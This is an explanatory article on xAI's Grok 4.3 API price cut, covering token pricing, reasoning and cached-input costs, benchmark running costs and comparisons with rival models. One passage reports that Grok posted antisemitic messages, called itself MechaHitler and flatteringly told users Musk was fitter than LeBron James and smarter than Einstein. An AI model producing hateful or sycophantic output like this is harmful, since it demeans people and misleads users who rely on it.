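# The Grok 4.3 API price cut and xAI's strategy of competing on price

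## How access to AI models is priced

On 30 April 2026 the AI company xAI opened its language model Grok 4.3 to outside developers at $1.25 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million tokens of output. Those prices were about 40% and 60% below the launch prices of an earlier model, Grok 4.20. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher on general tests but cost far more to run.

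Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok family of models, in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it on 2 February 2026. The business was called SpaceXAI by July and SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, by October. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) introduces it to software developers as "the AI unit formerly known as xAI".

Members of the public can use Grok through a chat app or a subscription. Developers buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. A shop might use one to draft replies to customers' emails. The provider charges for the amount of text sent and returned. The published rate is called the list price and is usually written with the input rate first and the output rate second, as in $1.25/$2.50.

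### Tokens, and why there are two prices

Providers charge for usage by the token. A token is a word or part of a word, typically a few characters long, which the model handles as a number. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens, and different models have different tokenizers. Prices generally refer to a model's own tokens, according to *Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. The same contract might therefore come to 10,000 tokens on one model and 12,000 on another, so the bills would differ even if the list prices were identical.

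Input and output have separate prices because they use the hardware differently. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases. First the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units fully busy. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on everything before it. During this phase the chips spend most of their time fetching the model's parameters and stored intermediate results from memory rather than calculating.

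*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates the difference in cost between input and output for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, running on Nvidia's H100 chip. If the chips were always busy, processing a million tokens would cost about $0.11. They reach only about 17% of that ideal while generating output, but Erdil expected 50% or more while reading input. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, and Erdil found that ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

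The ratio of output price to input price varies between providers. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, a ratio of eight. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.50 and $3, has a ratio of six. Grok 4.3 has a ratio of only two, which makes the model relatively attractive to customers who need a lot of output.

Much of that output never appears in the answer. A reasoning model first generates intermediate working, and each of these reasoning tokens costs the same as a token in the visible reply. xAI's documentation, in a copy that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June, lists both at the full output price. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) broke down the cost of a range of test runs and found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated text.

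Customers have some control over this through a setting called reasoning effort, which xAI's *Grok 4.3* page offers as none, low, medium or high. The setting can affect cost as much as the list price does. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave five competition maths problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and found that raising the effort from low to high increased the average cost of a call from about one cent to four. The model solved four of the five problems at both settings, but five problems are far too few to conclude that the extra effort doesn't help.

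### Cached input and long prompts

An API request usually carries no memory of the one before it, so the developer's software continues a conversation by sending the whole of it again. Providers avoid processing the same text twice by storing the results of the first pass and reusing them. They charge less for this reused text, which is called cached input. In SpaceXSI's October 2026 price list, *Key Information*, the cached rate is between 15% and 25% of the ordinary input rate, depending on the model. Developers can easily lose the discount because, according to xAI's documentation, changing earlier messages can stop the cache from working.

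Cached input matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and rereads its history at each step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) followed coding agents through five software tasks and calculated the bill at list prices for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. Those shares imply that an output token cost about fifty times as much as a cached one. The ordinary input price, the first figure on most price lists, applied to under 7% of the tokens.

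Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Grok 4.3's is one million tokens, enough for several novels. Long prompts are expensive to serve because, as Erdil explains, the chips must reread the stored results for the entire prompt each time they generate a token. Many providers add a surcharge to cover this. On SpaceXSI's list, all rates double for the whole request once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. At a hypothetical input price of $1 per million tokens, a prompt of 199,000 tokens would cost about 20 cents and one of 201,000 about 40 cents. Cached tokens also count towards the threshold, so an agent can cross it while adding very little new text.

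OpenAI's price list has the same separate columns for short and long prompts and for cached input. It also has one for "cache writes", a charge for putting text into the cache. Some services cost extra. SpaceXSI, for example, charges $5 per thousand web searches and doubles its token rates for customers who want their requests handled first.

### A small bill

Leaving aside caches and surcharges, a bill is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Suppose Model A costs $1 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, while Model B costs $2 and $4. Model A would probably be cheaper for a customer who summarises contracts, which takes a lot of input and little output, and Model B for one who turns short notes into long product descriptions.

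| Monthly work | Model A ($1/$8) | Model B ($2/$4) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: 10 million tokens in, 1 million out | $10 + $8 = **$18** | $20 + $4 = **$24** |
| Descriptions: 1 million tokens in, 2 million out | $1 + $16 = **$17** | $2 + $8 = **$10** |

Model A is cheaper for the contracts and Model B for the descriptions. The two cost the same when a customer sends four input tokens for each output token. Model A is cheaper when the ratio of input to output is higher than that, and Model B is cheaper when it is lower.

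The table assumes that both models use the same number of tokens for the same job, which real models rarely do. Suppose a Model C is priced at $1/$3, below Model B on both prices. If C reasons at length and generates 6 million tokens for the product descriptions where B used 2 million, the job costs $1 + $18 = $19 on C, nearly twice the $10 it costs on B.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to use. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, from competition maths to open-ended chat, and compared the bills for every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price had the higher bill. By the sum of its input and output prices, Gemini 3 Flash was 78% cheaper than GPT-5.2, yet it cost $643 to run on all the tasks, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. On one maths problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash generated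 more than 11,000 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 fewer than 600. Leaving reasoning tokens out of the bills reduced the number of these cases by 70%, which is good evidence that reasoning was the main cause.

A later version of the study found reversals in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons, Moon reports. Even at that higher rate, list prices ranked two models correctly about two times in three, so they are reasonable for a first guess but a poor basis for a budget. Chen and colleagues configured the models to use their full reasoning capability, so customers who turn the effort down may see fewer reversals.

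Requests to the same model also vary in cost. When Moon put 30 competition problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the median call cost about 10 cents and the most expensive cost $1.99.

### Comparing models by price and quality

A blended price reduces a price list to one figure by assuming a fixed mix of tokens. At three input tokens to one output token, Model A's blended price is (3 × $1 + $8) ÷ 4, or $2.75 per million, and Model B's is $2.50. At the contract customer's ratio of ten to one, A costs $1.64 and B costs $2.18, so A becomes the cheaper model. A blended price therefore means little unless the mix is stated. Artificial Analysis now assumes seven cached tokens and two fresh input tokens for every output token, which is closer to how agents use tokens than the three-to-one mix. Blended prices also don't account for one model using more tokens than another for the same task.

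The cost to run a model is the total bill for putting it through a fixed set of tests, so it reflects both token prices and the number of tokens the model used. Artificial Analysis calculates it on the tests in its Intelligence Index, and since June 2026 it has also published an average cost per task. In that month's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored within a point of each other on the index, but cost $1.78 and $0.99 per task respectively (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These costs are specific to that set of tests, and a customer with shorter or simpler work could see a different gap, or even a different order.

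The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the ten tests in version 4.0, which was in use when Grok 4.3 came out. In one, models produce documents and spreadsheets, and another AI model judges which of two results is better. Another sets 71 unpublished physics problems at doctoral level. Others cover coding, customer support and factual recall. Agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning each carry a quarter of the weight in that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests are mostly text and in English, so the index is of little use to a business that wants cheap translation into Bengali. Each score is for a model at a particular reasoning effort, and the same model at a lower setting will usually score less and cost less.

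Plotting scores against cost shows the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. In September 2026 one model on the frontier was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which Artificial Analysis gave a score of 42 at a cost of $0.25 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort got the same score but cost $1.40 per task. That setting was not on the frontier, since a customer judging only by score and cost had no reason to choose it. A model on the frontier can still score low. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was on it with a score of 26, about half that of the leaders, because no model as cheap scored higher.

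All such comparisons must use scores from the same version of the index, which changed often in 2026. Version 4.0 lasted from January to June, and Artificial Analysis issued eight revisions between then and November. By version 5.0.1, none of the original ten tests remained unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1, and 51 in September under version 4.3. The tests had become harder, so comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

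Cost figures have a similar break at version 4.1, in June, when Artificial Analysis began to count the discount for cached input. This lowers the measured cost of any model whose provider offers the discount. The scores and running costs published at Grok 4.3's launch predate the change, so they can be compared only with those of other models on version 4.0.

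## xAI's prices from Grok 3 to Grok 4.20

In the year before Grok 4.3, xAI's flagship models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, cost $3/$15. Its cheaper models, most of them named "Fast", cost a tenth of that or less. In March 2026, xAI lowered the flagship price to $2/$6 with Grok 4.20, while the Fast price did not change.

| Model | API release | Input | Output | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
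| Grok 3 | 3 April 2025 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 131,072 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 256,000 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | $0.20 | $1.50 | 256,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | $0.20 | $0.50 | 2,000,000 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | $0.20 | $0.50 | 2,000,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 2,000,000 |

The dates come from SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* and, for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, from xAI's launch announcements. Most of the prices come from xAI's announcements and documentation, but those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 come from saved copies of its API page, *The Next Frontier of Enterprise AI*. Long prompts cost more on some models. On Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, the input and output prices both doubled when a prompt reached around 128,000 tokens, so using most of Grok 4 Fast's context window cost $0.40/$1.00.

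### The flagships

xAI's *Grok 3* page recommends the model for business work such as extracting data, coding and summarising text. Grok 4 followed three months later at the same list price, but it was probably more expensive to use. Grok 3 answered without a separate reasoning stage. Grok 4 always reasoned first, and developers could neither see the reasoning tokens nor turn them off, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4* (2025). Since reasoning counts as output, the same question would usually have led to a bigger bill.

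xAI didn't sell Grok 4 on price. The launch announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), calls it "the most intelligent model in the world" and leaves out what it costs. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on the Intelligence Index of the time, three points more than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison thought it competitively priced, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also cost $3/$15. But o3 cost only $2/$8, according to a price table in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* (2025). xAI was charging more than OpenAI for a model that scored slightly higher.

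### The Fast models

xAI had a cheap model from the start of this period. In April 2025 it released Grok 3 Mini alongside Grok 3, at $0.30/$0.50. Artificial Analysis scored the Mini above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, both of which cost much more, as The Decoder's *Grok 3 Mini turns up the heat* reported. Speed was an expensive extra at that point: a quicker version of Grok 3 Mini cost $0.60/$4. From August, xAI used the word "Fast" for models that were both quick and cheap.

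The first was Grok Code Fast 1, a model for coding agents. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) says that the company built the model from scratch on a new architecture and found several ways to serve it faster, but does not describe them. It also says that, with xAI's launch partners, more than 90% of the input was regularly already in the cache, where it cost $0.02 per million tokens. At a rate of exactly 90%, input would cost an average of just under $0.04 per million tokens, about a fifth of the list price, and output, at $1.50, would cost about forty times as much as input.

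Grok 4 Fast came three weeks later and was the clearest case of xAI selling a model on its price. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) is subtitled "Pushing the Frontier of Cost-Efficient Intelligence". According to xAI, the model performed about as well as Grok 4 while using 40% fewer reasoning tokens on average. Grok 4 Fast scored 92.0% on one set of competition maths problems, compared with 91.7% for Grok 4. Grok 4 scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with 25.4% to Grok 4 Fast's 20.0%.

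xAI gave three reasons for the lower cost. The first was training: it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, to get more out of a smaller model. That training also accounted for the shorter reasoning. Finally, a single set of model weights now handled both quick answers and long reasoning, where xAI had previously needed two models. VentureBeat's *What to know about Grok 4 Fast for enterprise use cases* interpreted the release as a bet that efficiency would matter as much as size.

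xAI said that fewer tokens and lower prices together made it 98% cheaper to match Grok 4's performance. That figure is right if only output is counted, because Grok 4 Fast used 60% as many tokens at one thirtieth of the price, which comes to 2% of the cost. The input price fell only to one fifteenth of Grok 4's, so a customer with long prompts and short answers would have saved closer to 93%. Nearly all of the saving came from the lower list prices, since output would have been 97% cheaper even without any reduction in reasoning.

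xAI gave little explanation for the list price itself. A smaller model should be cheaper to serve because it needs less computation and memory traffic per token, but xAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its running costs. The announcement therefore doesn't show how much of the lower price reflected lower costs.

Grok 4.1 Fast kept the same prices in November and was aimed at agents. xAI launched it with a set of tools, such as web search and code execution, that the model could use on xAI's own servers, and cut the price of those tools by up to half, to no more than $5 per thousand successful calls. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), the company compared costs per task instead of per token:

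| Test | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-Eval | 63.9 at $0.046 | 45.5 at $0.107 | 41.2 at $0.065 |
| FRAMES | 87.6 at $0.048 | 86.0 at $0.058 | 85.0 at $0.078 |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest cost and the best score of the three models on both of these research tests, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for which xAI gave no cost, scored higher on FRAMES, with 90.9. The savings were modest given Grok 4.1 Fast's low token prices. On FRAMES it cost 17% less than GPT-5, while OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.1, the next version, were 6 times Grok 4.1 Fast's for input and 20 times for output. Tool charges may explain part of the difference. At $5 per thousand calls, one tool call costs as much as 10,000 of Grok 4.1 Fast's output tokens, so an agent that searches a lot saves relatively little from cheap tokens.

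### How developers received them

Reviewers liked Grok 4 Fast's prices. Willison's *Grok 4 Fast* found the model cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small models offered for similar work. TechTalks' *xAI’s Grok 4 Fast delivers top-tier AI performance* (2025) rated it level with Gemini 2.5 Pro at a price about 25 times lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's list price, $1.25/$10, was at most 20 times as high, so the figure presumably also reflects Grok 4 Fast's use of fewer tokens.

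Two months later VentureBeat (2025) called Grok 4.1 Fast one of the best-value models on the market. Its price table compared the model with the large models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the price gap looked bigger than in Willison's comparison. The table also listed Chinese models that were as cheap or cheaper. DeepSeek charged $0.28/$0.42, for a combined $0.70, the same as Grok 4.1 Fast, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Turbo cost $0.05/$0.20.

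Opinions of quality were more mixed. GitHub's chief product officer praised Grok Code Fast 1 for its speed and quality, but GitHub was a launch partner and xAI published the comment in its own announcement. The Decoder reported that early users found the model fast but said it struggled with more complex tasks. Many of those early users also paid nothing, because xAI made the model free for a limited time in coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It did the same with both later Fast models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The models' popularity during these free periods is weak evidence of how much developers would have used them at the list price, even though that price was low.

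Trust was a bigger problem than price. In July 2025, the week Grok 4 came out, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself MechaHitler. Willison wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build applications on Grok. Then, in the days around the release of Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok told X users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. VentureBeat expected some businesses to hold off on using Grok until xAI could show that the models on its API didn't share such biases. The article had no figures on lost customers, but a company choosing a model to answer its own customers would have had good reason to worry.

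### Grok 4.20 and the narrower gap

xAI did not bring out a successor to Grok 4 at the top of its API range for eight months. When xAI released Grok 4.1 to the public in November, developers got only the Fast versions, which VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate* described as xAI's flagship for businesses. Around January 2026 *The Next Frontier of Enterprise AI* still advertised Grok 4 as "the world's best model", at $3/$15.

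Grok 4.20 replaced Grok 4 as the flagship in March at $2/$6, a third less for input and 60% less for output. The price of cached input fell further, from $0.75 to $0.20, according to *Grok 4.20 Beta 0309 Reasoning*, a page on the price-tracking site CloudPrice. Agents that keep rereading their own history would have benefited most from that last cut. The flagship's output now cost 12 times as much as Grok 4.1 Fast's, down from 30 times with Grok 4.

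Grok 4.20 also used fewer tokens than Grok 4. According to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), Artificial Analysis spent $484 running its Intelligence Index on the reasoning version, about 70% less than on Grok 4. The lower list prices could have cut the bill by at most 60%, and only if the whole bill was for output tokens, so Grok 4.20 must have used at least a quarter fewer tokens.

By this time reviewers were treating price as the main attraction of xAI's flagship too. gu-log, a technology blog, joked that xAI couldn't win on test scores and had cut the tuition fees instead. The Decoder placed Grok 4.20 behind the newest models from the big laboratories but found it competitively priced by Western standards. xAI's API page instead promoted Grok 4.20 for its speed and for having the lowest hallucination rate on the market, meaning it made up answers less often than other models. The page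 reserved the term "cost-efficient" for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Three baselines for one price

Grok 4.3's $1.25/$2.50 can look like a small cut, a huge cut or a steep rise, depending on which earlier model it is compared with, because xAI had two price levels and had recently cut the higher one. The last column of this table shows what a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost on each earlier model. The same job costs $6.25 on Grok 4.3.

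| Earlier model | List price | Grok 4.3's input price | Grok 4.3's output price | Cost of the job on the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $3/$15 | 58% lower | 83% lower | $24.00 |
| Grok 4.20 at launch | $2/$6 | 38% lower | 58% lower | $12.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20/$0.50 | 6.25 times as high | 5 times as high | $1.10 |

Grok 4.20 is the natural baseline for xAI's latest price cut because it was the flagship before Grok 4.3, and Artificial Analysis (2026) used it. xAI later lowered Grok 4.20's price to match Grok 4.3's, and its *Grok 4.20* page now lists $1.25/$2.50, so the current documentation no longer shows the cut.

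The 83% figure is correct for output, but it combines two price cuts, in March and April 2026. The March cut accounted for $9 of the $12.50 difference in output price between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3. The figure also leaves out input, and with input included, the job in the table costs 74% less on Grok 4.3 than on Grok 4. That saving was real for anyone still using Grok 4, which CloudPrice's *Grok 4.20 Experimental Beta* shows was still on sale at $3/$15 after Grok 4.3 launched.

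Grok 4 is a poor baseline, though, for measuring how much cheaper Grok's abilities had become. If xAI was right that Grok 4 Fast roughly matched Grok 4, developers had been able to buy that level of performance for $0.20/$0.50 since September 2025, and Grok 4.3 cost more than that. The Fast models aren't an equivalent baseline either, because xAI built them as lightweight models and Grok 4.3 was its new flagship. Developers who needed the extra ability might have considered five times the output price reasonable, but those sorting support emails with Grok 4.1 Fast had little reason to switch until xAI withdrew the Fast models in May.

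## The Grok 4.3 price list and the size of the cut

xAI cut its flagship's input price by 37.5% and its output price by 58.3% with Grok 4.3, and left the price of cached input unchanged. Most customers who used the same number of tokens as before would have saved between a third and a half. Artificial Analysis' bill for running its tests fell by only about 20%, partly because Grok 4.3 generated more output than Grok 4.20 on the same tasks.

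### The launch

Subscribers got the model about two weeks before developers did. A beta appeared on Grok's website and phone apps on 17 April 2026, without a blog post or press release. Only subscribers to the $300-a-month SuperGrok Heavy plan could use it, according to Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026). Basenor's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026) reported that Musk had posted on X that xAI would improve the beta almost every day. xAI seems to have widened access later that month. VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* (2026), which draws on xAI's release notes, describes an April beta for subscribers to the $30 SuperGrok plan and X's $40 Premium+ plan.

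From 30 April, developers could use Grok 4.3 through xAI's API or OpenRouter and pay only for their tokens. The beta had cost $300 a month, which would now buy 120 million output tokens. VentureBeat covered the release the next day, and both its article and The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts* mentioned the price in the headline. VentureBeat thought low API prices were increasingly what set the Grok brand apart.

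The big cloud companies offered the model later. Google released a preview on 27 May, according to its *Grok 4.3* page, and Microsoft also offered a preview. Amazon began selling the model on 15 June through Bedrock, its service for using other companies' AI models, which had not carried xAI's models before (AWS, *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Google and Microsoft limited the context window to 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what xAI and Amazon offered. Google's preview also allowed only 100 requests a minute, which was enough to try the model but not to run a busy service, while xAI lists a limit of 37 a second on its own API.

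### xAI's pitch

Low cost got most of the attention, but it was only part of xAI's pitch for Grok 4.3. Eric Jiang, a developer at xAI, said the company had built the model for developers and businesses, with a focus on speed, low cost and tool use, The Decoder reported. xAI went further in its documentation, recommending that all developers move to Grok 4.3 as its "most intelligent and fastest model", according to VentureBeat.

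xAI had good grounds for calling the model its most intelligent, since it scored four points more than Grok 4.20 on the Intelligence Index. The speed claim is harder to support. In later measurements by Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.3 took about 16 seconds to begin its answer at high reasoning effort, and about 8 seconds at low effort. The April version of Grok 4.20 took about 7 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2*. Grok 4.3 did better against other companies' models. In June it needed an average of 1.5 minutes of generation time per index task, the shortest time Artificial Analysis reported among leading models.

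Jiang also co-wrote Amazon's launch post, *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*, which promotes the model's "token efficiency for high-volume inference". That was a reasonable claim relative to other leading models, which used more tokens than Grok 4.3 on Artificial Analysis' tests. But Grok 4.3 used about 44% more output tokens than Grok 4.20, so customers moving from that model would have seen token efficiency fall.

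### What xAI and Amazon charged

The table shows prices per million tokens. xAI's standard and long-prompt prices applied from the launch. Its batch and priority prices come from SpaceXSI's October 2026 price list, and Amazon's prices come from its Bedrock documentation.

| Service | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, standard | $1.25 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| xAI, prompts of 200,000 tokens or more | $2.50 | $0.40 | $5.00 |
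| xAI, priority | $2.50 | $0.40 | $5.00 |
| xAI, batch | $1.00 | $0.16 | $2.00 |
| Amazon, standard | $1.25 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Amazon, Priority | $2.19 | $0.35 | $4.38 |
| Amazon, Flex | $0.63 | $0.10 | $1.25 |
| Amazon, GovCloud | $1.50 | $0.24 | $3.00 |

Priority requests go ahead of others in the queue. Batch requests wait, usually for less than 24 hours, in return for a discount of 20% for Grok 4.3, according to xAI's *Pricing*. Amazon's Flex service, also for work that isn't urgent, takes 50% off, so it costs 37.5% less than xAI's batch service. GovCloud, Amazon's separate set of data centres for US government work, charges 20% more than the standard rate.

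xAI charges twice as much per token for long prompts, so a 400,000-token prompt costs $1.00, but the same text split into three prompts costs $0.50. Splitting works for reviewing contracts separately, but not for a question that depends on all of them. Amazon lists no higher rate for long prompts, so the unsplit prompt would cost $0.50 there. Customers with prompts of more than a million tokens couldn't switch from Grok 4.20, because Grok 4.3's context window was half the size.

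At launch, xAI charged its usual $5 per thousand calls for web search or code execution and $10 per thousand for searching attached files, according to VentureBeat. By October the charge for searching attached files had fallen to $5. Searches of X are more expensive than they look, because SpaceXSI charges for each post retrieved instead of for each search. At $5 per thousand posts, a search that returns 20 posts costs 10 cents, the same as 40,000 output tokens.

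xAI also charged $0.05 for a request that its safety filters blocked before the model generated anything. VentureBeat thought this could set a precedent for the industry. The charge is large next to the cost of a short exchange. A customer-support reply with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs $0.002, so one blocked message costs as much as 25 answered ones. If the filters blocked four messages in every hundred, the customer's total bill would roughly double. By October the price list limited the charge to requests sent through the Responses API, one of the company's two main request formats.

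Launch reports suggested that customers had to pay for reasoning on every request. VentureBeat described reasoning as permanently active, and The Decoder wrote that the model "thinks" before each answer. If reasoning was mandatory at launch, the option to turn it off came soon afterwards. Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which has data updated on 8 May, includes test results for a version without reasoning. Amazon's documentation still calls reasoning "always-on" but also explains how to disable it.

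The reasoning setting could matter more to a customer than the price cut. If the support reply above also needed 2,000 reasoning tokens, it would cost $0.007, and turning reasoning off would save 71%. The answers would probably be worse on difficult questions, because the model scored 31 on the Intelligence Index without reasoning, compared with 53 at its highest setting.

### How much customers saved

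The input price fell by $0.75 (37.5%) from Grok 4.20's launch price of $2, and the output price fell by $3.50 (58.3%) from $6. Artificial Analysis rounded these cuts to about 40% and 60% in its headline, as did The Decoder. Cached input already cost about $0.20 on Grok 4.20, according to The Rogue Marketing's *xAI Grok API Pricing May 2026* (2026), so its price didn't fall.

Most customers buy both input and output, so their saving lies between the two percentages. For a customer who sends *r* input tokens for each output token and uses no caching, the saving is:

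1 − (1.25*r* + 2.50) ÷ (2*r* + 6)

The saving gets smaller as *r* rises, because the output price had the larger cut. The next table applies this to several mixes and adds two that include cached tokens. Its prices are averages per million tokens of all kinds.

| Mix of tokens | Grok 4.20 at launch | Grok 4.3 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 1 output | $4.00 | $1.88 | 53% |
| 3 input, 1 output | $3.00 | $1.56 | 48% |
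| 10 input, 1 output | $2.36 | $1.36 | 42% |
| 7 cached, 2 input, 1 output | $1.14 | $0.64 | 44% |
| 90 cached, 7 input, 3 output | $0.50 | $0.34 | 32% |

The contract customer from the first section, who uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens a month, would have paid $26 on Grok 4.20 and $15 on Grok 4.3, a saving of 42%. The customer who turns short notes into product descriptions, using 1 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, would have paid $14 on Grok 4.20 and $6.25 on Grok 4.3, a saving of 55%.

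The last row, which is close to the mix of the coding agents in the first section, has the smallest saving in the table. The price of cached input stayed the same, so its share of the agent's bill rose from 36% on Grok 4.20 to 53% on Grok 4.3. xAI promoted the model for agents, but customers who want long answers to short prompts get a larger saving.

Tool charges reduce the saving further. If a research agent uses 40,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens and makes ten web searches, the tokens would have cost 10.4 cents on Grok 4.20 and 6 cents on Grok 4.3, a saving of 42%. The searches add 5 cents on either model, which brings the totals to 15.4 and 11 cents and reduces the saving to 29%.

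All these figures assume that the two models use the same number of tokens. A customer whose jobs needed more output on Grok 4.3 would have saved less. But output cost 2.4 times as much on Grok 4.20, so a job with the same input would have cost more on Grok 4.3 only if it needed more than 2.4 times as much output.

### Why the test bill fell by only 20%

Artificial Analysis paid $395 to run its Intelligence Index on Grok 4.3, around 20% less than on the latest version of Grok 4.20, according to its *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). That Grok 4.20 version, 0309 v2, came out on 7 April. The 20% difference implies that 0309 v2 cost about $494 to test, close to the $484 that gu-log reported for the March version.

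Artificial Analysis noted that the bill fell even though Grok 4.3 used about 44% more output tokens. The extra output explains only part of the gap between the price cut and the saving. Each output token cost 41.7% as much as before, and there were 1.44 times as many, so the output part of the bill fell by 40%. If the amount of input stayed the same and there was no caching, the input part fell by 37.5%.

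The total should therefore have fallen by 37.5% to 40%, from $494 to between $296 and $309, whatever the mix of input and output. The actual bill was about $90 to $100 higher. Rounding can't explain the gap, because output alone would account for it only if Grok 4.3 had used at least 92% more output tokens, rather than 44%.

Cached input is one possible explanation, because its price hadn't changed and a bill with a lot of it would have fallen less. For the bill to fall by only 20%, cached input would have had to make up about half of Grok 4.20's test bill. That isn't impossible for tests with many steps, but Artificial Analysis probably didn't count the cache discount at the time. An archived copy of its late April page for GDPval-AA, one of the index's tests, divides the cost into input, reasoning and answers, with no category for cached tokens. A copy of the firm's handbook from May also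 bases blended prices on ordinary input and output alone. The firm began to count the discount only in June.

A more likely explanation is that Grok 4.3 used more input. Both models were given the same questions, but in tests of agents, a model's behaviour affects how much it reads. Because agents reread their history at each step, total input grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, an agent that takes 20 steps reads 420,000 tokens in all, while one that takes 25 steps reads 650,000, or 55% more.

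The index contained tests long enough for this to matter. GDPval-AA, which has models produce documents and spreadsheets, allowed up to 100 turns per task before June. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk in which a speaker from Artificial Analysis said that agents can take 20 to 100 turns on a task and that this drives up token costs. Grok 4.3 also improved most over Grok 4.20 on GDPval-AA. It may have improved by taking more steps, although a model can also improve without doing so.

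The increase in input would have had to be large. If input accounted for half of Grok 4.20's bill, Grok 4.3 must have used about 60% more input to reach $395. If input accounted for three quarters, the increase would be about 39%. Artificial Analysis' launch report gives the change in output tokens but not in input tokens, so it can't confirm this explanation. Its later cost figures can't either, because they include cached input and come from different tests.

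xAI's later cut to Grok 4.20's price, in place by 9 June according to Design for Online's *xAI* (2026), gave customers who were happy with that model the lower prices without the extra tokens. At those prices, and without caching, the April version's test bill would have been between $206 and $309, depending on its mix of input and output. Grok 4.20 was then at least a fifth cheaper to run than Grok 4.3 on the same tests, for a score four points lower.

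## Grok 4.3's prices against rival models in May 2026

In early May 2026, a job with three input tokens for each output token cost about a seventh as much on Grok 4.3 as on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and about a third as much as on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some Chinese models and one of Google's smaller models were cheaper than Grok 4.3. The cost gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was wider on Artificial Analysis' tests, because those models used more tokens and each token cost more.

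### List prices

The last column shows the cost of three million input tokens and one million output tokens, with no caching and no prompt long enough to incur a surcharge.

| Model | Company | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $5.00 | $30.00 | $45.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $2.00 | $12.00 | $18.00 |
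| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full price | DeepSeek | $1.74 | $3.48 | $8.70 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | $8.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | $1.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| **Grok 4.3** | xAI | $1.25 | $2.50 | **$6.25** |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | $0.60 | $3.00 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | $0.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, discounted | DeepSeek | $0.435 | $0.87 | $2.18 |
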